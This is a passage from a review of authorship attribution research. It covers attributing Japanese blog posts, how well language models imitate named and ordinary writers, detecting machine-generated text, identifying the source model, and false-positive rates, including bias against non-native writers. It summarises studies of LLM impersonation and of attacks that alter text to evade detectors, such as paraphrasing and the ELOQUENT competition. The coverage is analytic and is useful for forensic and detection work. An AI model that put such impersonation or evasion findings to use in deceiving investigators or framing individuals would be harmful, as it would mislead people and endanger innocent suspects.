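Two of the researchers' five classical systems use features specific to Japanese. Writers can often choose whether to put a word in hiragana, katakana or kanji, so one system counts the characters of each type. Japanese also has no strict rules about where commas go, so the other counts commas together with the character next to them. The two embedding systems are Japanese versions of RoBERTa that the researchers fine-tuned to recognise authors.

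To combine systems, they extended the calibration formula:

log(likelihood ratio) = α + β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + …

The fitted weights allow for overlap when two systems respond to the same habit. Multiplying the separate likelihood ratios would be simpler, but it would count that shared evidence twice.

| System | Cost |
|---|---|
| Character types | 0.841 |
| Commas | 0.814 |
| Function words | 0.630 |
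| Part-of-speech pairs | 0.542 |
| Character-based RoBERTa | 0.540 |
| Character pairs | 0.471 |
| Word-based RoBERTa | 0.388 |
| Best combination of classical systems | 0.440 |
| Both RoBERTa systems | 0.362 |
| Character pairs and word-based RoBERTa | 0.346 |
| Character pairs and both RoBERTa systems | 0.329 |
| Best combination overall (five systems) | 0.325 |
| All seven systems | 0.329 |

The word-based RoBERTa was the best single system, but combining it with counts of character pairs improved performance more than combining it with the other RoBERTa. The classical counts must therefore contain some information about authorship that the neural networks did not capture. Adding more than three systems brought almost no further improvement.

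Comma counts were weak alone, but adding them to character pairs improved attribution more than adding function words did. Function-word counts and character pairs probably carry much of the same information in Japanese, where many function words are only one or two characters long.

Combining methods reduced errors modestly. The equal error rate, measured at the cut-off where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of pairs, was 11.8% for the best classical combination, 10.4% for the two RoBERTa systems and 9.3% for the best combination overall. All the posts were about the same length, so the study can't show whether combining helps more with short texts or long ones. It also didn't control for topic, so some of the gain could come from bloggers who wrote twice about the same hobby.

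The most extreme likelihood ratios need caution even after calibration. One same-author pair received a ratio of about 10²⁸, largely because the blogger often typed several commas in a row. Ghatpande and colleagues call this implausibly large, more than is typical of DNA evidence, and treat it as a sign of instability. The best combination gave one pair by different people a ratio of about 65 in favour of shared authorship, which could count heavily against an innocent suspect if the jury heard no other evidence.

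### Choosing a method

For long texts and a few known candidates, Delta or a trained n-gram classifier is a sensible first choice. Both need far less writing of known authorship than a fine-tuned network, and an expert can show which words or characters produced the answer. The *Federalist* comparison suggests that a general-purpose embedding is a poor substitute.

Neural methods work better on short texts. If there are at least several thousand training pairs of the same kind as the disputed texts, a fine-tuned language model is likely to do best. Otherwise a style embedding is the practical option, though any method is likely to make many errors with only a couple of tweets.

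An investigator searching thousands of accounts needs LUAR or a similar method, because prompting a language model with every candidate's writing costs too much. The investigator can then examine the top results more closely. Habib and colleagues describe a similar system by Tan and colleagues, which narrows the search to 20 candidates before making a final choice.

CISR or StyleDistance is safer than LUAR or STAR when the candidates all write about one subject, or when a suspect's known writing is about something quite different from the disputed text. However, they are somewhat less accurate on texts with ordinary topics. If the two groups of embeddings give different results, topic is a likely reason.

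In a court case, character n-grams and an embedding together are probably better than either alone, provided that the expert calibrates the result on texts like those in dispute. Blog posts, for example, are unsuitable for calibrating a comparison between emails and text messages. Rankings also change so much between datasets that a trial on similar texts of known authorship is a better guide to choosing a method than its benchmark ranking.

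## What remains of an author's style after a language model rewrites a text

In most experiments on how language models change a writer's style, researchers ask a model to imitate a particular person's writing, then test the result with the methods they use on human authors.

### Proust, Céline and Yourcenar on a bus

*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* uses much the same approach as the Queneau experiment. Its source texts are Stéphane Tufféry's 96 versions of a story about a Paris bus journey, some of them pastiches of writers such as Balzac and Hugo. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash each rewrote every version in the style of each of three novels, producing 864 imitations. The novels were Marcel Proust's *Du côté de chez Swann*, Louis-Ferdinand Céline's *Voyage au bout de la nuit* and Marguerite Yourcenar's *Mémoires d'Hadrien*. The prompt named the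 author and the book but included no passage from it, so the models had to rely on their training. The researchers also took 96 original passages from each novel.

A linear SVM trained on the character n-grams in 80% of the original passages correctly classified 56 of the remaining 58 by author (96.6%). It then assigned 66% of the imitations to the intended author.

| Imitations assigned to the intended author | Proust | Céline | Yourcenar | All |
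|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 84% | 81% | 63% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47% | 81% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 54% | 65% | 56% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time. A classifier that responded only to Tufféry's text would do no better, because it would give all three rewrites of a story the same label. The result is good evidence that the rewrites become closer in style to the right authors.

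It is harder to say how far the imitations fall short. The 58 test passages come from the same novels as the training passages, so the classifier could identify many of them from the names of characters and places. Those names wouldn't normally appear in a text about a bus journey, so the classifier might also do worse on a real text by Proust on that subject. The fall from 97% to 66% therefore reflects the change of subject as well as imperfect imitation. Testing the classifier on the three authors' letters or essays would have helped to separate these effects.

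In many of its errors, the classifier confused Proust with Yourcenar. It labeled 107 of the 288 imitations of Proust as Yourcenar, and 73 imitations of Yourcenar as Proust. It labeled only 8 of the Proust imitations and 22 of the Yourcenar imitations as Céline. Céline's prose sounds like speech, so his style may have been easier for the models to avoid than the styles of two more formal writers were to keep distinct.

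The researchers repeated the test with function words. Accuracy was 83% on the held-out originals and 53% on the imitations. On GPT-4o's imitations, accuracy was 85% for Yourcenar but 26% for Proust, which is worse than guessing. The classifier probably labeled many of GPT-4o's texts as Yourcenar's regardless of whom they imitated. If so, GPT-4o used similar function words for different authors, and the high accuracy for Yourcenar is weak evidence that it imitated her successfully.

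GPT-4o's imitations of Ernest Hemingway have sentences about as short as those in *The Old Man and the Sea*, but their vocabulary is more varied. Even when GPT-4o had a 15,000-word excerpt to copy from, Cosine Delta separated its stories from the novel.

### Why the embeddings rank the models differently

The French study also embedded all 1,248 texts with thirteen models, none of them a style embedding such as LUAR. On two-dimensional UMAP maps, the researchers measured how far each text was from the centre of its group. They then compared Tufféry's stories with each of the other groups, such as the imitations of Proust, by correlating two differences:

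difference in distance = Tufféry story's distance from its centre − other text's distance from its centre

difference in feature = level of the feature in the Tufféry story − level in the other text

The features include sentence length, parts of speech, variety of vocabulary, letter frequencies and the number of named people and places. The researchers count an imitation as faithful if its correlations resemble those for the author's own passages. By this measure, Mistral again did best on Proust, and GPT-4o did best on Céline and Yourcenar, although the n-gram classifier had recognised GPT-4o's imitations of Céline least often.

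The researchers' explanation is that the classifier responds mostly to letter patterns, whereas the embedding measure covers a broader profile of the author. A more basic reason is also that a correlation stays the same if every value of one variable rises by the same amount. If all the imitations had sentences ten words longer, every difference in sentence length would change by ten, but the correlation would not change. The measure therefore can't show whether the imitations have sentences as long as Proust's, which is the kind of information a classifier uses. It shows only whether texts with more of a feature tend to lie further from the centre of their group.

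Every comparison also includes the same 96 stories by Tufféry, which may explain some of the similarity between the correlations for Proust and those for his imitators.

The correlations are small. The largest, 0.21, is for names in Yourcenar's own passages and accounts for about 4.5% of the variation. The largest for imitations, 0.175, is also for names. How many people and places a text names depends on its subject as well as its author's style.

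As in the Queneau experiment, the researchers seem to have based their significance tests on pairs of texts. With only 192 independent texts, a correlation must reach about 0.19 to be significant at the 1% level, even before the paper's correction for multiple tests. In the comparisons with original passages, only the correlations for names in Proust and Yourcenar are that high. The researchers write in the abstract that embeddings "reliably capture authorial stylistic features", but in the conclusion they describe the embeddings' sensitivity as "moderate-to-weak", which is closer to the evidence.

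The paper's clustering scores don't strengthen the case. The three classes were Tufféry's stories, the original passages and the imitations. The researchers report a mean purity of 0.66, but the imitations make up 864 of the 1,248 texts, so standard purity can't be below 0.69. Twelve of the 13 models score lower than that. Either the researchers used a different formula or the scores contain an error.

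### Imitating ordinary people

Criminals are more likely to impersonate private individuals than famous novelists. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists could still identify the impersonation because the two used semicolons for different grammatical purposes.

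Zeng and Nini tested whether a language model would do better by having GPT-4o rewrite one person's text in the style of others. They used emails from employees of the energy company Enron, text messages and tweets. Their four prompts ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which GPT-4o wrote several plans and drafts and voted on the best. Six verification methods, including LUAR, STAR and LambdaG, mostly rejected the rewrites as the work of the people being imitated. None of the prompts was consistently better than the others.

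Some methods rejected imitations more often than real texts by the wrong person. On the emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher, in relative terms, for imitations than for real texts by the wrong person. This is partly because LUAR did badly on the real texts. It rejected at most 59% of them, since its rejection rate for imitations can't exceed 100%. LambdaG and the imposters method rejected imitations slightly less often than real texts by the wrong person.

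Zeng and Nini suggest that GPT-4o's rewrites could be distinguished from the target authors' writing because they contained too little repetition. People tend to reuse favourite words and phrases, but the rewrites had a more varied vocabulary than the target authors' texts in all three collections. Every rewrite in a collection started from the same source text, which kept the content constant. However, this means the experiment used only three source texts, and their vocabulary may have affected the result.

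*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could imitate 400 ordinary writers. GPT-4.1 summarised real texts by each writer. Each model received a summary and five other texts by the same person, and had to write the summarised text in that person's style. The researchers trained attribution networks on the writers' real texts and checked how often the networks ranked the right person among the top five candidates for an imitation.

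| Right author in the top five | Authors | Real texts | GPT-4o with five examples | GPT-4o with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 94.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |
| Emails | 150 | 79.8% | 59.7% | 28.6% |
| Blog posts | 100 | 95.5% | 39.4% | 17.2% |
| Reddit posts | 100 | 89.7% | 27.1% | 18.8% |

A comparison of the last two columns shows that GPT-4o scored high on news even without seeing any of a journalist's writing. The networks ranked the journalist among the five most likely authors for 84% of these articles, so the summaries must have revealed the author through the topic. The effect of adding examples of the author's writing is a better measure of imitation. The examples closed about 61% of the gap between GPT-4o's unaided texts and the real ones for emails, but only 28% for blogs, 25% for news and 12% for Reddit. These figures still don't measure style alone, because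 real texts also contain details that the summaries leave out.

Verification has the same problem. The researchers compared each generated text with the real one it was based on, so the two had the same content. GPT-4o's emails passed as the real author's 85% of the time without examples and 96% with them. Its blog posts passed only 8% of the time without examples and 19% with them.

Giving the models ten examples rather than two made little difference. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse. The share of emails for which the right author ranked in the top five fell from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples on one topic show too little of the range of a person's style.

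### Continuing what someone has written

In *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, Jemama and Kumar (2025) report much more successful imitations. They tested five open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families on student essays, using a verification program that combines character n-grams with a small semantic embedding. The program compares the distance between two texts with stored distances for same-author and different-author pairs.

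| What the model received | Imitations accepted as the author's |
|---|---|
| Statistics about the author's style | 3–7% |
| One paragraph by the author | 68–95% |
| Two paragraphs by the author | 91–100% |
| The first half of an essay, to continue | 97–100% |

The program may have been recognising essays rather than authors. Each same-author pair consisted of the first and last 500 words of one essay, so the two passages shared a topic. The program was 97.5% accurate on these pairs and on pairs from different essays, but one that recognised only topic could also do well. A model that continues an essay stays on its topic, so the near-perfect scores in the last row are weak evidence that the model copied the author's style.

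The results with one or two paragraphs are harder to dismiss, because the prompt with one paragraph told the models to change the subject. But Jemama and Kumar don't report whether the models did so. They also report that the program was 94.5% accurate on a second collection of essays, but the counts of right and wrong answers give 85%.

A stricter test is to compare a model's continuation with the author's own. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) did this with 600 passages of 500 words from six genres. Each passage came with the author's next 500 words and continuations by GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which were told to match the passage's style. Abbas used CISR to choose the continuation closer in style to the passage, and separately asked GPT-4o which one a person had written.

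| Human continuation chosen over GPT-4o's | CISR | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast transcripts | 100% | 33% |
| Film and TV scripts | 95% | 68% |
| Blogs | 85% | 69% |
| News | 84% | 67% |
| Fiction | 70% | 96% |
| Academic writing | 55% | 73% |
| All | 82% | 68% |

The CISR column also measures how well GPT-4o imitated the authors. In academic writing, GPT-4o's continuation was closer to the opening than the author's own in 45 of 100 cases, so CISR did little better than chance at distinguishing them. Academic prose follows strict conventions, which leave less room for individual habits. On the podcasts, CISR made no mistakes, but this may be due as much to the untidy punctuation of transcripts as to how the speakers talk.

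As a judge, GPT-4o chose its own version of the podcasts over the real one two thirds of the time. In the example Abbas prints, the human text rambles and GPT-4o's is polished, so the judge may have treated polish as a sign of a human writer. It was better at rejecting Llama's continuations. Its overall accuracy was 85%, compared with 81% for CISR on the same comparisons, a difference that could be chance. Both methods were given an easier task than deciding whether a particular person wrote a text.

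### Newer models and stronger methods

All of these experiments used models that are now out of date. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six newer ones between December 2025 and January 2026. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles and gave each model three reviews by one person. The model then had to review a different kind of product in that person's style.

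They measured success with LUAR. Among real reviews, the average distance was 0.20 between two by the same person and 0.37 between two by different people, and the cut-off that best separated the two groups was 0.265. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations succeeded, meaning they fell below the cut-off, 32.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.5% of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, and GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never.

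An imitation that passes this test may still not match the reviewer's style closely. The chosen reviewers' own reviews were on average 0.13 apart, but an imitation could pass at twice that distance.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its reviews contained about 700 sentences taken word for word from the examples, even when the prompt forbade this. Claude's contained no more than 17 with either prompt. The reviewers themselves repeated 58 sentences from one half of their reviews in the other half. An investigator should therefore search for reused sentences before treating a close match in style as evidence of authorship.

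More consistent writers seemed easier to imitate, even within this consistent group. For Gemini, the rank correlation between the spread of a person's reviews and the distance of the imitations from those reviews was 0.66. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because the average distance from a new text to a scattered set of reviews tends to be larger than to a compact set, however good the imitation is.

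Gupta and Ishihara tested no older models, so their results can't show how much imitation has improved. The results do show that imitation through simple prompting still usually failed with the leading models of early 2026. Several of the companies that made those models have since released stronger ones.

Fine-tuning may work better than prompting. Abbas summarises *IMPersona*, a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues in which people exchanged messages with models impersonating someone they knew. Models fine-tuned on that person's messages were more convincing than models given examples in a prompt, although the fine-tuned models sometimes jumped between topics. However, convincing a friend also depends on getting facts about the person right, so it is a different test from passing a verification program.

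More deliberate attacks can also defeat verification programs. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues, who used open models to rewrite texts. Their most successful attacks imitated another author 78% of the time and hid the original one 92% of the time. Hiding an author is easier in principle, because the rewrite doesn't have to resemble anyone else's writing. Ordinary rewriting may leave more of an author's style intact than these best-case attacks did.

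### When a model edits a person's draft

A model that improves a person's draft may replace some of the writer's habits with its own, even if nobody is trying to impersonate anyone. If many people use the same model, their writing could become more alike.

The best evidence for this in these experiments comes from models writing new texts. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to tell the reviewers and the six models apart, and the classifiers were about 87% accurate with either word counts or LUAR embeddings. Although the models were imitating 100 different people, most of their reviews were still recognisable as the work of a particular model. On maps of the LUAR embeddings, the reviews by GPT 5.2, DeepSeek and Grok mostly lay apart from those of the people these models were imitating.

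Some of these differences may be superficial. The list of the most useful words contains "don't", "I've" and "it's" twice each, probably because the program treated curly and straight apostrophes as different characters. Even light editing could change which apostrophe a text uses.

These results make it likely that heavy rewriting pulls different writers towards one style, but they don't measure the effect on human drafts. Correcting a few spelling mistakes should affect style much less than rewriting every sentence. To test this directly, researchers could have one model edit drafts by many people and measure the stylistic distances within and between authors before and after.

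In real reviews, the average LUAR distance is 0.37 between texts by different people and 0.20 between texts by the same person. Suppose that editing reduced the first distance to 0.25 and left the second unchanged. On average, a person's texts would still be closer to each other than to other people's texts, but the old cut-off of 0.265 would accept many pairs by different people as the work of one person.

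Editing can therefore mislead an investigator. If a model has edited an anonymous letter but not the suspect's emails, the real author may look like a poor match. If it has edited both, an innocent suspect may look like a good match. The likelihood ratio can account for this only if the comparison texts have been edited in the same way. An investigator who suspects that a model edited the letter could have that model edit texts by many other people, then check how many of them resemble the letter as closely as the suspect's emails do.

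## Detecting synthetic text and identifying the model behind it

Language models have distinctive writing habits, so detecting synthetic text (text written wholly or largely by a model) is a form of authorship attribution. Gupta and Ishihara's classifiers could usually recognise these habits even when the models were imitating people. A prompt can change a model's tone, but the same trained network still generates every word, and one instruction is unlikely to change all of its habits. Human readers mostly miss them. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which even experienced academics recognised GPT's academic writing only about half the time.

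Many detectors learn from thousands of texts labeled as human or synthetic. Others flag text that a language model predicts unusually well. According to *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026), trained detectors get worse when the text comes from a new model or domain, while prediction-based detectors get worse when the source model is unknown or someone has edited the text.

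### Detection from a few examples

Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, tested whether a style embedding that had learned only from human writing could detect synthetic text. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect a few texts by the suspected model and embed them together with LUAR.
2. Embed the disputed texts in the same way.
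3. Flag the disputed texts if the cosine similarity is above a cut-off.

A teacher could get the samples by giving the essay question to several models.

For some of the tests, Llama-2, ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote Amazon reviews in the style of real reviewers. The other tests used a public collection that includes Wikipedia articles and reviews of research papers. The texts had at most 128 tokens each, and the table shows results for groups of ten texts from the same source.

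The researchers scored each method only at false positive rates of up to 1%, because a detector that often flags human writing as synthetic is of little use. They scaled the score so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A score of s means the method detects a fraction of about 2s − 1 of the synthetic groups, averaged over this range of false positive rates. The last column uses this conversion.

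| Method | Training texts | Score | Synthetic groups detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | Reddit, Twitter and Stack Exchange | 0.968 | 94% |
| LUAR | Reddit only | 0.958 | 92% |
| Prototypical network | Political posts by people and older models | 0.948 | 90% |
| CISR | Reddit | 0.933 | 87% |
| Average logarithm of each word's rank in GPT-2's predictions | Books and web pages | 0.775 | 55% |
| SBERT (semantic embedding) | Several sources | 0.716 | 43% |
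| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | GPT-2's output and web pages | 0.587 | 17% |

LUAR and CISR did well without training on synthetic text, which is good evidence that features that distinguish people from each other also distinguish people from models. The comparison with OpenAI's detector and the GPT-2 ranks is uneven, though, because those two methods received no samples from the suspected model.

Ten texts of this length come to almost 1,000 words. A teacher could get them by splitting a long essay, but a forum moderator with one short post has much less evidence. If each text favours a synthetic source by 2 to 1 and the texts are independent evidence, ten of them favour it by 1,024 to 1. If each favours it by only 1.1 to 1, reaching 1,000 to 1 takes 73 texts. This helps to reconcile two theoretical results that Huang and colleagues describe, that detection is nearly always possible with enough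 samples and that it is becoming harder. As models get better at writing like people, each text provides less evidence, so a detector needs more texts.

### Detection with counted features

Classical features can also work well when the human and synthetic texts are all of one well-defined kind. In *Stylometry Recognizes Human and LLM-Generated Texts in Short Samples* (2025), Przystalski and colleagues classified ten-sentence texts with decision trees, using counts of vocabulary, grammar and punctuation features. Accuracy reached 98% on equal numbers of texts from Wikipedia and GPT-4. Encyclopedia articles follow strict conventions, however, so a classifier trained on them may do much worse on student essays.

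Huang and colleagues consider such detectors easier to explain than neural ones, but warn that some features generalise poorly. Their survey reports, for example, that synthetic texts tend to repeat terms within a paragraph. Zeng and Nini later found the opposite in GPT-4o's imitations, which repeated words less than the real authors did. These imitations would have misled a detector that treated repetition as a sign of machine writing.

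*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), on an entry to that year's PAN competitions, gives a more extreme example. In a task on recognising models' step-by-step reasoning, some features specific to one model differed by more than 1.5 standard deviations between the classes in the training data but never occurred outside the training domain. For the main detection task, the team therefore used 44 features that have a meaningful value in any text, such as sentence counts and the rates of punctuation and contractions. The team gave up some accuracy on the training texts in the hope of losing less on new ones.

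### Detection scores on *STEB*

*STEB* tests detection by clustering. Its standard datasets mostly have one class for human writing and one for each language model, with up to 28 classes. A separate test uses texts altered to evade detection and has only two classes, human and machine. The table gives V-measure multiplied by 100.

| Representation | Standard texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 36.0 | 100.0 |
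| StyleDistance | 30.1 | 70.1 |
| LUAR-MUD | 28.2 | 75.0 |
| LUAR-CRUD | 25.2 | 72.6 |
| Stylometric features | 24.1 | 0.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23.1 | 35.3 |
| STAR | 22.8 | 100.0 |
| CISR | 22.8 | 64.3 |
| TF-IDF n-grams | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| E5-large-v2 (semantic) | 9.5 | 0.2 |

DeBERTa-v3-large scores highest on the standard texts without any training on authorship. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining, in which it learned to spot replaced words, a task that resembles detection. This is plausible, since RoBERTa-large lacks this training and scores 13 points lower. But the smaller DeBERTa-v3-base had the same training and scores 29.6, slightly below StyleDistance, so the training objective can't be the whole reason.

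A low score can come from confusing two language models with each other as well as from confusing a model with a person, so these figures aren't detection rates, and DeBERTa's score of 36 doesn't mean that it finds 36% of synthetic texts. The stylometric features beat STAR here by little more than one point.

The scores for altered texts are higher mainly because two classes are easier to separate than 28. They come from only three datasets, each with 200 human and 200 synthetic texts. A score of 100 means that k-means separated all 1,200 texts perfectly without labels. Several other representations scored close to zero. These extremes suggest that the two classes differ in something simple, perhaps formatting, that dominates some embeddings and hardly affects others. The scores are therefore weak evidence that DeBERTa or STAR would detect altered text elsewhere.

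### The PAN competitions

PAN replaced its authorship verification contests with a detection task in 2024. At first, systems had to pick the human-written text from a pair. This proved too easy, so in 2025 they had to judge one text at a time. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of 24 systems averaged 0.99 across several measures of accuracy, compared with 0.92 for the best of the organisers' simple baselines.

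The winning system used fairly small language models fine-tuned to classify texts. Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2025), in *Unibuc*, took a more classical approach. They fed embeddings from language models to four standard classifiers, including an SVM and logistic regression, and combined the classifiers' votes on each text. In their experiments this reached an F1 of about 0.99, comparable to fine-tuning.

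The high scores partly reflect the choice of texts. The training and test data came largely from the same sources, and about 80% of the human training texts were excerpts from nineteenth-century novels. Fourteen language models wrote the synthetic texts, including continuations of the novels in the original author's style. A detector could therefore succeed partly by distinguishing Victorian prose from modern imitations of it, an ability that would not help it classify a student's essay.

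Systems did much worse at recognising how a person and a model had worked together. A second task in 2025 had six categories:

- a person wrote the text
- a person wrote it and a model polished it
- a model wrote it and a program disguised it as human writing
- a person began it and a model continued it
- a person and a model each wrote parts throughout
- a model wrote it and a person edited it

The best F1 score was 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the best baseline, even though the dataset contained more than half a million examples. A university that lets students polish their essays with a model but not generate them would need a detector to make this kind of distinction.

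For the 2026 task, the models had to imitate specific human authors. The organisers also planned to include new models and unannounced alterations in the test set, though the texts would be of the same kinds as in training. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) gives the scores of three baselines on the validation data, which participants could use to check their systems:

| Baseline | How it works | Average score | AUROC |
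|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Learns from TF-IDF features of labelled texts | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Binoculars | Measures how well language models predict the text | 0.877 | 0.918 |
| Compression | Compares texts by how well they compress | 0.786 | 0.786 |

The SVM's average obscures its higher error rate on human texts. In a sample result on the same page, with scores identical to the SVM's, the program flagged 66 of 1,277 human texts as synthetic, a false positive rate of 5.2%. It missed only 1.2% of the synthetic texts.

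### New models and altered texts

A detector trained on known models can miss text from a new one. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues found in earlier work that OpenAI's o1 was much harder to detect when the training data contained only other models, so in 2025 they used texts by o1 and o1-mini only for testing.

The SVM's results suggest how much such surprises can matter. The SVM and the other two baselines date from the 2025 competition, which used the same validation data as the 2026 one. No baseline scored above 0.92 on the 2025 test set, so the SVM must have lost more than 0.05 between validation and test. The new models are not the only possible cause, because the test also contained deliberately altered texts. The winning system scored 0.99, so a stronger detector can handle at least some new models and alterations.

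Participants in ELOQUENT, a partner competition, tried to produce synthetic texts that evaded the detectors. The detectors' average miss rate ranged from 8% to 63%, depending on how the participants had produced or altered the texts. No method fooled every detector with all of its texts. Each set contained only 22 texts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the range is wide enough that a single detection rate for "altered text" is not very informative.

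On the 22 human texts used for comparison, the average false positive rate was 15%. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues attribute this entirely to two texts, part of the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. But two texts out of 22 can account for a rate of at most 9%, so either the detectors flagged other human texts too or the reported rate is wrong.

Style embeddings have the same problem with altered text, but they are easier to update. When Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues ran synthetic texts through a paraphrasing program, LUAR detected fewer of them. Comparing the texts with both the original known samples and paraphrased copies of them reduced the drop. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) argues that attempts to evade detectors leave stylistic traces. To cover a new model, an investigator needs only a handful of its texts and no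 new training, but must still know or guess which model to sample.

A company can also make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. One method divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes the model favour green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 140 would be very unlikely by chance.

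In *Overview of PAN 2026*, Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) say that many AI companies now use watermarks and announce a new contest to test how well these survive automatic rewriting. Checking for watermarks can't detect text from models that don't add them, and people can run many open models on their own computers. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote a text.

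### Identifying the source model

*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tests whether writing style reveals which model wrote a text in a system where several language models assess political statements. Models in such systems may judge a text differently if they can identify the model that wrote it. Removing the models' names would prevent this only if the writing itself didn't reveal the source.

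Dietrich fine-tuned T5-base, a small language model with 220 million parameters, to identify which model wrote a text. Four of the five classes were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large, which each analysed 55 political statements five times with the same instructions. The fifth class, labelled "unknown", contained texts by Qwen and Llama models. The classifier's F1 was 0.978 on analyses of 24 new statements. It recognised Claude and Mistral perfectly and scored lowest on Gemini, at 0.945. About 440 training texts were enough to reach 0.977 in a separate test, also on statements absent from training.

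Topic can't explain this result, because every model analysed the same statements and the test statements were new. The models' overall vocabulary doesn't explain it well either. When Dietrich compared texts by TF-IDF, two analyses of the same statement had an average cosine similarity of 0.589. The average was 0.104 for one model's analyses of different statements, barely higher than the 0.082 for texts by different models. The classifier must have relied on more specific habits. GPT-5.2, for instance, often used the phrase "not verifiable as stated", and Claude laid out its analyses consistently.

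Prompted models varied much more. Without examples, Claude scored an F1 of 0.705 at identifying which of the four named models wrote a text, and Llama did no better than guessing. With 40 labelled examples, Claude reached 0.996 and Llama 0.387. A capable model can therefore learn to recognise other models' styles from a prompt, but only if the prompt includes examples.

The results come from unusually favourable conditions. All the texts serve the same purpose and follow the same instructions, and Dietrich used a setting that makes a model's word choices less random. Essays that students generate with their own prompts would vary more.

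The "unknown" class also doesn't test how the classifier handles a new model. Dietrich describes Qwen and Llama as models that the classifier had not seen, but its training data included texts by both, so it had learned "unknown" as a fifth style. It would have to assign text from a truly new model to one of the five classes, and the text's style might lead it to the wrong one. Dietrich suggests that a model trained on another company's outputs might inherit that company's style, in which case the classifier could attribute its text to the wrong source with high confidence. A method that compares similarities with a cut-off can at least return "none of these".

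### How many flags are wrong

A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee that most flagged essays are synthetic, because the answer also depends on how many synthetic essays there are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of synthetic essays and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. In a pile of 1,000 essays, it would on average give these results:

| Synthetic essays | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
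|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | about 20 | 69% |

The general formula is:

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

If a detector catches 90% of synthetic essays and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.02, or 45. If 1% of essays are synthetic, the odds that an essay is synthetic are 1 to 99 before it is tested. A flag raises them to 45 to 99, so a flagged essay is still more than twice as likely to have a human author.

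Competition scores can therefore be misleading about how well a detector would work in a school. In PAN's validation data, 64% of the texts were synthetic, and only 3% of the texts the SVM flagged were human-written. If 10% of a school's essays were synthetic and the SVM's error rates stayed the same, 32% of the essays it flagged would be human-written.

A second detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but detectors often make the same mistakes. Two independent detectors with the rates in the table would both flag a human essay only 0.04% of the time. Even if just 1% of essays were synthetic, only about 5% of the essays that both flagged would be human. Agreement between real detectors is weaker evidence than these figures imply. In the ELOQUENT test, for example, most detectors rated the Maastricht Treaty, which people wrote, as at least somewhat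 suspicious.

Even when a detector correctly flags generated text, the writer may not have broken a rule. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues note that several major scientific conferences now allow some generated text in papers.

### Non-native writers

A detector's false positive rate can be much higher for some groups of writers than its overall average. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as synthetic, but they classified essays by American schoolchildren almost perfectly. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, their average false positive rate fell to about 12%.

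This suggests that the cause was predictability. People still learning a language tend to use common words and simple constructions, which are easy for a language model to predict. Detectors that treat predictable text as synthetic will flag their writing.

The bias isn't inevitable. Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained and tested detectors on essays by a large, carefully chosen sample of people taking the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. They found almost perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native speakers. Liang and colleagues had tested existing, publicly available detectors on a small set of essays. The two results are compatible and suggest that a detector's training data matters a great deal.

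A university would therefore need to test any detector on its own students' writing, ideally from before ChatGPT, and calculate the false positive rate separately for non-native speakers. If that rate were 10% instead of 2%, and 10% of their essays were synthetic, half of the non-native speakers the detector flagged would be innocent.

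## Profiling and identifying anonymous authors

Detectors can mistake a non-native speaker's essay for a machine's because writing reflects the writer's background. Profiling uses the same kind of evidence to infer the writer's traits. Identification, which researchers often call deanonymisation, links an anonymous text to a named person or to another of the author's accounts.

Profiling and identification can both draw on style and content. If an anonymous post says "I done my shift at the Hull depot and its freezing", the verb form and missing apostrophe are style, while the depot is content. A careful writer can leave out the depot but may not notice that the verb form is also a clue.

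### Inferring traits

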